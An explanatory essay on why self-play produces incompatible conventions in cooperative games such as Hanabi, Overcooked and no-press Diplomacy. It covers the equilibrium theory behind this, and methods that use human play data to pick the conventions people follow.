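# Why self-play does not teach AI systems to coordinate with people

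## Self-play, cooperative games and unfamiliar partners

In self-play, an AI system learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself. This method has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, where the players win or lose together, it often produces agents that work well with each other but poorly with any other partner, including people.

The standard example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They rely on hints, each of which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) trained agents (programs that act in a game) to play it in pairs. They noticed that the hint "red" or "yellow" had come to mean that the partner's newest card was playable,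 whatever its colour. After such a hint, the partner played that card next in more than 80% of cases. This is a very good code because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, and one hint is now enough to settle what to do with it.

No person would immediately understand the code, as *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) notes, and most people would read a different meaning into it. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports that even first-time players hint at cards that are ready to play, and assume that hints about their own cards mean the same. Someone who hears "red" will therefore tend to play the red card, and if it isn't playable, the team loses one of its three lives.

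David Wu, who had written a rival Hanabi program by hand, reviewed sample games for Foerster and colleagues and found most of the agents' hints sensible and explicable in human terms. Only a few struck him as weird. A person could therefore probably follow much of such a game, which makes the occasional misreading harder to anticipate.

The red-or-yellow rule is a *convention*, meaning a shared way of acting that works because the others follow it too, though a different one would have worked just as well. For example, green and blue could have been used to send the same message.

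### Policies, equilibria and two kinds of game

A small game can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Two drivers meet on a narrow road in a country without traffic law, and each can swerve to their own left or right. If both choose the same direction, they pass safely and each gets 1 point. Otherwise they collide and each gets 0. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses the side of the road as an example of a choice that agents have no good way to settle without prior coordination.

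A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it can observe, such as "always swerve left". A *joint policy* consists of one policy for each member of a team, such as "both swerve left". In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward. The road game is one example, and Hanabi is another, since its players share a final score. In a *two-player zero-sum game*, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Chess is an example if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

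A *best response* is the policy that earns most against, or with, given partners. Opposite a driver who always swerves left, the best response is to swerve left. An *equilibrium* is a joint policy from which no player gains by changing alone, so that every policy in it is a best response to the rest. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, write the condition as

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

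where π is the joint policy, π₋ᵢ is the part of it that belongs to everybody except player i, and Vᵢ is what player i can expect to earn. "Both left" meets the condition, and so does "both right".

An equilibrium doesn't have to be a good outcome. Bard and colleagues describe a bad one in Hanabi, where nobody tries to convey information and everybody ignores what the others tell them. No player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the others would ignore useful hints and give none worth listening to.

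For a team of two, Hu and colleagues write the aim of self-play as

π* = arg max J(π₁, π₂),

that is, find the pair of policies with the highest expected reward J when those two play together. Several pairs can tie for the maximum, and then the formula gives no reason to prefer one of them. In the road game one training run may end at "both left" and the next at "both right". These are *incompatible joint policies*: each scores well intact, but badly when their members mix.

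Unfamiliar opponents are less of a problem in two-player zero-sum games. Self-play reaches an equilibrium if it converges, and in these games equilibria are interchangeable, so two players can follow strategies from different equilibria without either doing worse. A chess program can therefore train only against itself and still compete well against unfamiliar humans.

### Three kinds of score

The *self-play score* is the reward a team earns when its members trained together. It is J(π₁, π₂) again, measured after training. A high score shows little more than that the learner has found some good way to play. The agent has learned to collaborate with what *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) calls "its identical twin".

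The *cross-play score* measures how well agents that trained separately play together. Given two joint policies A and B, researchers pair A's first player with B's second, then B's first player with A's second, and average the results. A and B usually come from the same learning algorithm and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance events of a training run. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this version inter-seed cross-play.

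Suppose a laboratory trains ten pairs of drivers for the narrow road, and five pairs settle on left and five on right. Pairing every first driver with every second driver gives a table of 100 scores. The ten on the diagonal are the self-play scores, all equal to 1. In forty of the other ninety pairings, both drivers swerve the same way, so the average cross-play score is 40/90, or about 0.44. The difference between the two averages, here 0.56, is the self-play/cross-play gap. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) and many other papers use this gap to measure failure. On this road, clashing conventions explain the whole gap. In a richer game, part of it can have a more ordinary cause, such as an agent that stalls because its partner left a plate where the agent never saw one in training.

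Cross-play is popular because it needs no human participants. Researchers use it as a proxy for *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner from the first encounter, without joint training or prior agreement. Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play scores between training seeds necessary for this but not sufficient. An algorithm whose own runs cannot cooperate with each other is unlikely to cooperate with strangers, but ten runs may agree on a convention that no outsider would think of. The original problem was also narrower than the name suggests. Hu and colleagues imagined several AI designers who cannot compare policies beforehand, and asked which learning rule all of them should adopt. The new partner in that problem, unlike a human partner, has therefore been trained with the same learning rule.

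The remaining score is the one agents get with people, or with something that resembles them. Human trials are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a *human proxy*, a program trained on human play that stands in for people in tests. Carroll and colleagues recorded about sixteen sessions of people playing together in each of their game's kitchens and divided the recordings into two sets. They made a model from each set by behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict what people did in recorded play. They let agents train with the first model and reserved the second for testing, as the proxy. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues test with the AH2AC2 bots, which learned from more than 147,000 games played by humans. They also use the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows a written set of conventions popular among human players. This bot is not strictly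 a proxy, because it did not learn from human games.

A proxy resembles a person only as closely as its data and training allow. The models that Carroll and colleagues trained to imitate human players sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that broke the deadlock with a random move. A good score with such a partner is some evidence that a system can coordinate with people, but weaker evidence than a good score with a real person.

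### The test games

**Overcooked** is a research version of a video game about running a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues put two cooks on a small grid with onions, dishes and pots. At each time step, a cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of it. A soup needs three onions in a pot and 20 time steps of cooking, after which a cook must put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery adds 20 points to a shared score, so a score of 200 means ten soups. A test game lasts 400 time steps.

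The names of the five kitchens recur in the literature. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. Asymmetric Advantages places each cook closer to a different part of the job. In Coordination Ring, both cooks travel around a loop, where they can block each other. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them the long way round. Both cooks can always see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything.

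For **Overcooked V2**, Gessler and colleagues limited each cook's view to a few squares, added ingredients, and had the program draw a recipe at random at the start of each game. Only a cook near the recipe display can see the recipe. A delivery earns points only if the dish matches it, and an optional penalty for wrong dishes can push a team's score below zero.

The six new kitchens come in three classes, with two kitchens in each:

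- In *Grounded Coordination* one cook sees the recipe and the other has to prepare it. A button reveals the recipe to the second cook for a while, at a cost in points. "Grounded" means that the information is true whatever the sender intended. A private code, such as an onion left on a certain counter, saves the fee but works only with a partner who knows it.
- *Test-Time Protocol Formation* has no button. The cooks do learn when a delivery succeeds, so two strangers could work out a code by trial and error during the game.
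- *Demo Cook* offers neither button nor feedback. The informed cook can only start the dish and leave its partner to infer the rest from the ingredient in the pot.

**Hanabi** is a card game for two to five players, with a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card in place, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one per hint, and regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. Under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but some papers let it keep its points, so average scores from different papers may not be comparable.

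Hints are scarce by design. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 in a two-player game: the eight starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell players the colour and number of all 25 cards they need. Good teams make up the difference with conventions that give extra meaning to the choice of hint.

**Yokai** is also a card game, in which the cards lie face down on the table. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a test for AI agents. The team has to move the cards until each colour forms one connected group, with three colours in the nine-card version and four in the sixteen-card version. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards and moves one card, then either turns a hint card face up or places an already revealed hint card on one of the cards in the layout. A hint card may show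 several colours, and the hint need not be true. Once a card has a hint on it, nobody can look at it or move it again. Some tests keep showing the agents the colours they have already seen, so that they don't have to remember them.

A player may end the game at the start of a turn. If the colours are in order, the team earns 5 points for every hint card still face down and 2 for every one turned up but not yet placed. Each placed hint adds 1 point if correct and subtracts 1 if wrong. Ending the game before the colours are in order forfeits the win. With two players and nine cards there are four hint cards, so the maximum score is 20, but a team could reach it only by ending the game before touching any cards and happening to be right. A team that uses every hint correctly and never ends early gets 4, so a score of 7 is much better than it looks beside the maximum.

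**Diplomacy** without messages ("no-press") differs from the other games here because its players compete. Seven powers fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. All players give their orders at the same time, telling each unit to hold, move, support another unit or take part in a convoy across water. A support order strengthens another unit's move or defence, even if that unit belongs to a different power. It works only if it exactly matches the other unit's order, so without messages, players have to guess what their neighbours will order.

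If the survivors agree on a draw, Bakhtin and colleagues give each player the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. A player with 10 centres against six rivals with 4 each would get 100/196, or about 51%. The scores always add up to the same total, but two of the seven players can gain together at the expense of the other five. The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games therefore do not apply to the full game, though they do apply to a variant that has the same map and rules but only France and Austria as players.

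## Why self-play carries over to strangers in zero-sum games but not in cooperative ones

A chess program trained only against itself can do well against strangers because of a property of two-player zero-sum games. The proof of this property is short, and one step fails for cooperative games.

### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

Suppose Rosa picks a row of this table and Carl picks a column at the same time. Carl then pays Rosa the number in that cell.

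| | y | y′ | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **x′** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **z** | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The pair (x, y) is an equilibrium because no row gives Rosa more than 2 if Carl plays y, and no column reduces Carl's loss below 2 if Rosa plays x. The pair (x′, y′) is an equilibrium for the same reason. Suppose Rosa learned x in one training run and Carl learned y′ in another. When they play each other, the result is still 2, even though neither has trained against the other's policy.

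This happens in every two-player zero-sum game. Let u(x, y) be what Rosa earns on average when she plays x and Carl plays y, so Carl earns −u(x, y). Take any two equilibria (x, y) and (x′, y′), worth v and v′ to Rosa.

1. At (x, y), Carl cannot gain by changing alone. His gains are Rosa's losses, so nothing he does can push her below v. In symbols, u(x, b) ≥ v for every policy b, which means that x guarantees Rosa at least v.
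2. At (x′, y′), Rosa cannot gain by changing alone, so u(a, y′) ≤ v′ for every policy a. Carl's policy y′ therefore concedes at most v′.
3. Let x meet y′. Step 1 gives u(x, y′) ≥ v and step 2 gives u(x, y′) ≤ v′, so v ≤ v′. The same reasoning for x′ against y gives v′ ≤ v. The two equilibria are therefore worth the same, and u(x, y′) and u(x′, y) both equal v.
4. The pair (x, y′) is itself an equilibrium, because Carl cannot push the result below v while Rosa plays x, and Rosa cannot lift it above v while Carl plays y′.

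Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called this the interchangeability condition and stated that two-person zero-sum games always meet it. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, prove this by showing that each equilibrium policy is a "maxminimizer", the best choice for a player who assumes that the opponent will do as much harm as possible. This assumption is reasonable in these games because an opponent who wants to win is trying to do harm.

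It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, because any of them will work against an opponent who learned a different one. If the game is balanced, for instance because the players draw lots for who moves first, then v is zero and a program at equilibrium will not lose to anyone on average.

Step 1 holds for every policy b, so it also covers opponents who play badly. If Carl plays column w by mistake, Rosa gets 5 instead of 2. His mistakes can raise her payoff above v but never lower it below v.

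The guarantee covers only Rosa's minimum payoff. If Carl always plays w, Rosa could earn 9 by switching to z, but her equilibrium policy doesn't make that switch. Real programs also reach an equilibrium only approximately. If the best possible opponent could gain ε by departing from the policy that Rosa's program trained against, her guaranteed minimum drops to v − ε.

### Where the argument breaks

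Nash's paper also contains a tiny common-payoff game, in which both players receive the number in the cell:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | −10 |
| **b** | −10 | 1 |

Both (a, α) and (b, β) are equilibria, and no outcome is better than either. But if Rosa learned a in one run and Carl learned β in another, each loses 10. Nash marked the game "Unsolvable", his label for a game whose equilibria are not interchangeable.

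In a cooperative game, the proof fails at step 1. In the zero-sum game, Carl couldn't gain by changing his policy alone, which meant he couldn't lower Rosa's payoff. In the cooperative game they share the same payoff, so it means only that he can't raise hers, or u(x, b) ≤ v. Step 2 already gave an upper bound, so we now have two upper bounds on the payoff of (x, y′) and no lower bound. Even if Rosa and Carl each play half of an excellent joint policy, these bounds don't rule out their doing very badly together.

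Self-play can carry over to strangers in some cooperative games. In another of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if they choose a and α, and 0 otherwise. This game has only one best joint policy, so if two separately trained teams both found it, a player from one team would coordinate perfectly with a partner from the other. Coordination between such teams can fail only when a game has at least two best joint policies whose parts are incompatible.

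Human error is a separate problem, and it arises even when only one joint policy is best. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with two small game trees in which the AI chooses left or right, and then the human does.

In the competitive tree, the AI expects the human to answer a move to the left with the reply that is worst for the AI, so it goes right, where it expects 3. The human then makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the AI goes left because the best continuation from there gives both of them 8. The human makes a mistake here too, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree. In both trees the AI assumed the human would play perfectly, which was cautious when the human was an opponent but optimistic when the human was a partner.

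Carroll and colleagues also give an example from their Overcooked kitchens. A cooked soup is waiting near the human, who stands close to the dishes, and the AI is facing a pot that still needs an onion. The layout makes it most efficient for the human to turn round and fetch the onion while the AI delivers the soup, but most observers would guess that the human is about to pick up a dish and deliver the soup. An AI that expects the human to play optimally also heads for the dishes, so both go after the same soup and nobody fills the pot.

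A more skilled human would not make that mistake. But skill does not help in Nash's game, because neither player has made a mistake. Rosa's a and Carl's β each belong to a perfect solution.

### The missing partner

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), and the learner gets to choose both of them. The designer of an assistant wants something different:

arg max J(π, h), choosing only π,

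where h is the policy of the human partner. For a system that will work with many people, the goal is the average of J(π, h) over all of them.

The rules of the game determine J, and a simulator can estimate it for any two policies, but the designer does not have h. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) lists what a complete description of a cooperative game contains: the players, the possible states, each player's actions and observations, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the rewards, the starting state and the number of steps. Nobody could work out from such a description which conventions people follow, such as which side of the road they drive on.

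A chess programmer doesn't know the human's policy h either, but this matters much less in chess because an equilibrium policy earns at least the game's value v against any opponent.

More computing power cannot fill the gap, since a larger computer would still have only the same description of the game to work from. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. If agents learned a cooperative game from scratch and could send each other any message, they would almost certainly not end up using English, even with unlimited computation and memory, and would do poorly with an English speaker.

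A designer could replace h with a worst-case assumption about the partner, which works well in zero-sum games but poorly in cooperative ones. In one cooperative game, two players each pull one of ten levers, and both get 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. A player who always pulls lever 3 is guaranteed nothing, because the partner might pull lever 4. The safest policy is to choose a lever at random, with equal chances, because under any other policy the worst possible partner would pull a lever that the player pulls less than one time in ten. This guarantees an average score of only 0.1, a tenth of the maximum. The player also averages only 0.1 with a partner who always pulls lever 3.

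In Nash's game, the safest policy is to toss a coin. It yields 1 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of −4.5.

In a cooperative game, worst-case play guards against a partner who is trying to hurt the player, which no partner has a reason to do. Anyone who deliberately pulled a different lever would lose just as much as the other player. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, limits its argument to those games because in other games one player is generally not trying to minimise another's reward.

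Assuming that the partner is sensible doesn't help much in choosing a lever. A sensible partner who expects to be matched could pull any of the ten. If all ten are equally likely, every policy scores 0.1 on average, including always pulling lever 3.

Game theorists call this problem *equilibrium selection*. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general solution in 1988, but Treutlein and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute for large games. The solution is also designed to ignore what the options are called, so it cannot single out one of ten levers that differ only in their labels. People are free to use those labels to choose one.

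### Counting the alternatives

Even simple tasks allow many conventions. Suppose one player must tell another which of n things is true, using one of n signals. Any code that gives each meaning its own signal works perfectly with a partner who knows it. There are n choices of signal for the first meaning, n − 1 for the next, and so on, which gives n! codes. With five signals there are 120. Hanabi's hints name five colours and five numbers, and ten signals can be matched to ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways.

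If the sender and receiver each choose one of these codes at random, the receiver decodes any given meaning correctly with probability 1/n, so the two codes agree on one meaning on average, however large n is. With n = 5, the message gets through 20% of the time, the same as if the receiver ignored the signal and guessed. Whichever code the sender uses, 44 of the 120 codes the receiver might be using get every meaning wrong. With a random stranger, then, a perfect private code is no more useful than sending no message, and it can be worse if the receiver acts on the message with confidence.

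The number of possible combinations of habits multiplies in the same way. Two cooks can go round a kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise, either cook can handle the dishes, and they can pass onions over one counter or another. If k such choices are independent and each has two equally good answers, there are 2ᵏ best joint policies, or 1,024 for ten choices.

How much this lowers the score depends on the task. Two randomly chosen joint policies agree on half of the ten choices on average. A mixed team still gets about half the points if each disagreement loses only that choice's share of the reward, but it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts if a single disagreement makes the whole task fail.

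These figures assume that every convention is equally likely. A learning algorithm may arrive at the same few conventions in most of its training runs, so the figures don't reliably predict cross-play scores. People's choices are even less random, which is why they can often coordinate with strangers.

### How people choose among equals

One way people coordinate is by following precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and don't mind which. If they met at Luigi's last week and the week before, each has a reason to go there again, because each expects the other to.

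The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention, published in 1969, on problems like this one. For Lewis, a regularity in how the members of a population act in a recurring situation is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to it and expects the others to;
- they all have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes;
- each of them wants everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does;
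- there is an alternative regularity that they would want everyone to follow in the same way if nearly everyone followed that one instead.

Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Lewis took the theory of coordination games from the economist Thomas Schelling. According to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Lewis was the first to analyze games that members of a population play with each other repeatedly. The population is the part that matters for AI, because different populations can settle the same game differently. Drivers in Britain and France face the same road problem with the same payoffs, but the British drive on the left and the French on the right. A visitor couldn't work out which country drives on the left just by thinking about roads, and would have to learn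 it from the people who live there or from someone else who knows.

Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of Lewis's definition, though *Convention for One* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has alternatives, and gave the example of an imagined isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. If he is right, anyone who wants to write down human conventions can't find them all by asking people, because some will show up only in how people act.

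*Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, in the form of arbitrary patterns that help past and future selves coordinate. A self-play run produces similar conventions. Its agents settle on arbitrary patterns that work among copies of themselves, and these patterns hold only within that run.

People facing a problem for the first time have no precedent to follow, but Schelling observed that they still do much better than chance because some options stand out. In one of his examples, two people share a prize if they name the same whole number. Someone who might otherwise pick a personal favourite does better to look for the number that is most clearly unique when matching a stranger. The usual choice is 1, because it comes first. Economists call such an option a *focal point*.

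Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tested the idea in controlled experiments in two 1994 papers, *The Nature of Salience* and *Focal points in pure coordination games*. Some of their results supported Schelling's distinction between picking an option and coordinating on one, though the two kinds of answer differed in relatively few of the tasks.

In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published a sharper test, in which some people picked an option, others guessed what a picker had chosen, and the rest tried to match one another. Offered Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, the pickers most often took Jaguar, the guessers most often said Ferrari, and the matchers most often chose Ford. If people see the list as three luxury cars and one ordinary one, then "the ordinary one" identifies a single car, while "a luxury one" could mean any of three. The matchers were therefore doing more than predicting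 what the other person liked. However, only one of the team's two experiments strongly supported this explanation.

Another of their lists contained the prizes 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 8, which the players would receive only if they chose the same item. Most pickers took a 10, but the most common choice among the matchers was the 8, the only prize that appeared once. An algorithm could also find that answer from the payoffs alone. Hu and colleagues built their method for zero-shot coordination around the same kind of case, in which one of ten levers is worth 0.9 and the others are worth 1. In the list with the Ford, however, the four options are identical to a learning algorithm that receives only the rules and rewards, because neither indicates that one option is an ordinary car.

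Partners may also disagree about which convention they prefer. Two friends may want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) calls such situations bargaining problems. An earlier draft on the subject by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, measured how separately trained agents handle one. In each round, two players choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Agents trained to maximise the total reward settled on B, and agents trained with a penalty for inequality settled on S. Each kind did almost as well with separately trained agents of its own kind as with its training partners, but when agents of different kinds were paired, both averaged 0.00. An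 agent could avoid this by accepting whatever the other player insists on, but then any partner that refused to compromise would get its way.

### One algorithm in two versions of Diplomacy

In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues applied the same learning method to a game with the two-player guarantee and to one without it. Their agent, DORA, learned no-press Diplomacy from scratch, without human games. On each turn it proposed a limited number of possible orders for every player, looked one turn ahead, calculated an approximate equilibrium among those options and played its part in it. DORA then trained the network that evaluates positions to predict the estimated value of that equilibrium.

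A player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so good ones are easy to miss. DORA therefore tried changes to the orders of neighbouring units and kept those that improved the result. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that an idealised version of DORA's learning procedure converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but this version leaves out the approximations needed for a game as large as Diplomacy.

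DORA, which had never seen a person play during its training, was first tested against top players of the Diplomacy variant that has only France and Austria. They could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, widely considered the harder side. It averaged 87% overall, or 78% after a statistical adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

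Self-play had brought DORA close enough to an equilibrium to beat strong human players, but a dedicated opponent could still find large weaknesses. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to defeat DORA, and that program won 90.5% of its games.

In the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues had one copy of an agent play with six copies of another. Seven equally good, compatible players would each average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One of the opponents was SearchBot, a strong earlier program that had learned from human games and also looked one turn ahead.

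| Single player | Six other players | Score of the single player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Each agent did badly as the outsider, as one would expect if each group had its own way of playing. A difference in strength cannot easily explain these numbers. If DORA were simply worse than SearchBot, a lone SearchBot should have done very well against six DORAs, but it scored almost nothing. If DORA were simply better, it should have scored above 14.3% among the SearchBots, which it did not.

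The match between the two DORA runs is more informative because they used the same learning method and differed only in random seed. One run may well have been stronger than the other, but a difference in strength would not put both below 14.3%. This was a single pair of runs, so it can't show how often separate runs end up incompatible.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the result to the rule that a support order must match the move it supports. Two players who want to attack a third must agree on who attacks, who supports and where, and several plans may be equally good. An agent that learned one plan will keep failing among players who learned another.

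The researchers also trained an agent with much the same method but started it from networks that had learned from human games. The most successful version kept using the human-trained network to propose orders during training. It scored 36.3% as the only outsider among six SearchBots, compared with DORA's 11.0%, but only 3.2% among six DORAs. The starting point seems to have determined which group of players the agent could work with.

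DORA had some success with unfamiliar players. Against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program based on human play, it scored 22.8%, though SearchBot scored 49.4% in the same position. DORA's results with people were mediocre, even though the same method had beaten top players in the two-player game. In the tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues held for their 2022 paper, a version of DORA averaged 13% over 50 games with six people each, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

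The seven-player game is also zero-sum, but the guarantee requires exactly two players. Step 1 of the proof relied on Carl's gains being Rosa's losses, but with seven players, a rival's gain may be someone else's loss. A rival may also be able to hurt Rosa badly without losing anything, and she has no protection against that.

Adding a player can turn a cooperative game into a zero-sum one. For example, the two drivers on the narrow road each get 1 if they swerve the same way. If we add a bystander who makes no decisions and loses the total they win, the three payoffs always add up to zero. The drivers still face the same problem, and two drivers from different training runs will still collide half the time if each run picks a side at random.

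Self-play can succeed without a guarantee, and six-player poker is the best-known example. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that a program that learned by self-play had reached superhuman strength at the game, although the two-player proof does not cover it. Bakhtin and colleagues describe six-player poker as highly adversarial. A poker player seldom needs a particular opponent to make a matching choice, while a Diplomacy player who wants to break through a defended border usually needs a neighbour to submit a support order naming the right unit and destination.

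## The view that human play must select the convention

When several ways of cooperating are equally good, the rules of a game don't determine which one players should use. One answer is to choose based on records of human play.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, treat a group's conventions as an equilibrium that its members already play and to which a newcomer must find a best response. In their example, a self-driving car trained in a simulator learns not to crash, but drives on the wrong side of the road for the society it will join. More training would not help, because the car already does as well as it can in the simulator.

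Carroll and colleagues conclude that cooperative AI has to "explicitly account for human behavior". Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of agents that would not arrive at English by themselves, and add that people may use only a few of the countless possible conventions.

A learner may need very little human data to find out which convention people use. Seeing one car go by, for example, is enough to show which side of the road to use. The methods below use anywhere from 20 observed actions to about 240,000 complete games.

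### Copying people and training with the copy

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The designer collects pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is what a person did in it, and trains a network π to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all the pairs. The clone can serve as the agent itself. It follows human conventions wherever the recordings show them, but it also copies people's mistakes. In situations the recordings don't cover, its behaviour is largely arbitrary, and one odd move can lead to a situation even less like the recorded ones.

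A second method uses the clone as a training partner. The designer freezes the clone and makes it part of the simulator, so the learner has an ordinary problem with one policy to improve. The clone stands in for the unknown human policy h, and the learner looks for a best response to it. This agent can become more skilful than the people in the recordings while still fitting their habits.

Carroll and colleagues tested both methods in their five Overcooked kitchens. After discarding incomplete and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 recorded games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long. This was too little data for a clone to learn from a full picture of the kitchen, so they gave it 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to each cook. The best-response agent began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with one clone. A second clone served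 as the human proxy for testing.

The best-response agent was compared with agents trained by self-play and by *population-based training*, in which a group of agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best replace the worst. Both kinds scored very well with their training partners. They struggled to match even the plain clone when paired with the proxy, while the best-response agent did much better.

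The proxy's poor play explains only part of the drop. Carroll and colleagues also trained a reference agent directly with the proxy, and this agent scored far more with it than the self-play agents did.

A good model of the partner mattered just as much for a program that planned its moves instead of learning them. In the two kitchens where planning was feasible, a planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act did well, but one that expected it to act like the training clone got stuck in loops, even though the proxy and the training clone were both made from recordings of the same kind of player.

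Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test the agents with human partners. Each participant played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best-response agent scored higher than the self-play and population-based training agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training). In some kitchens, it scored more with a human partner than two humans scored together.

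The differences were still smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route for delivering soup even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy could not learn during a game, so it probably made self-play look worse than it would have with a person.

Some failures were clearly clashes of convention. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected traffic to move in one direction for a given part of the job. When a person went the other way, the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave up. The best-response agent insisted on the shorter path when it was fetching soup with a plate, but tended to follow the human's route when it was carrying onions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its partner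 filled the bottom one.

A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with one exposes the learner to more situations. The benefit the study found might come from that variety and have little to do with people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training, which should also make agents more robust, failed in the same way. But they accepted that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

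### Letting a few observations choose the equilibrium

A clone has to learn from recordings both how to play and which convention to follow. Lerer and Peysakhovich saw that self-play can do the first job if the recordings do the second. In their method, *observationally augmented self-play*, each agent i maximises

expected reward + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s),

where the sum runs over the observed actions of the player whose role it has. The reward pushes the agents towards some equilibrium, while the second term pulls them towards one that is consistent with the observations. The number λ sets the strength of that pull.

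In the first experiment, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty ordinary training runs produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. A newcomer trained with the new method adopted the group's convention after observing 20 actions, two from each of the ten drivers. An agent trained only to imitate the same 20 actions could not drive well.

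In the second experiment, which was about language, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. There are at least 6,840 codes (20 × 19 × 18) with a different symbol for each landmark. Cloning was enough to learn the speaker's part, which is only a list of three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, who also has to navigate, but a listener trained by augmented self-play did well with relatively few observations.

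The third experiment used a game in which one convention is better than the other but hard to discover. Two agents on a grid could each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Hunting is worthless unless the partner hunts too, so ordinary training never led to joint hunting. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards to create agents that hunted. Given a moderate number of observations of those agents, a learner with the original rewards often learned to hunt, and earned more than agents trained together without observations. Human play could therefore be useful even when the rules favour one convention, if self-play is unlikely to find it.

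Forcing agents to imitate can also create equilibria that the original game didn't have. Suppose five players each choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other player who makes the same choice. The stable outcomes are all A and all B. If the designer forces one player always to choose A, four Bs and one A also becomes stable. Reducing λ to zero during training avoids this, although a fixed λ caused no visible problems in these experiments.

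The "existing group" in all three experiments consisted of trained agents that had settled into an equilibrium, which people may not have done. Carroll and colleagues trained with a clone because human players make mistakes, and a method that assumes they are playing an equilibrium may produce wrong inferences from their actions.

### Penalising departures from human habit

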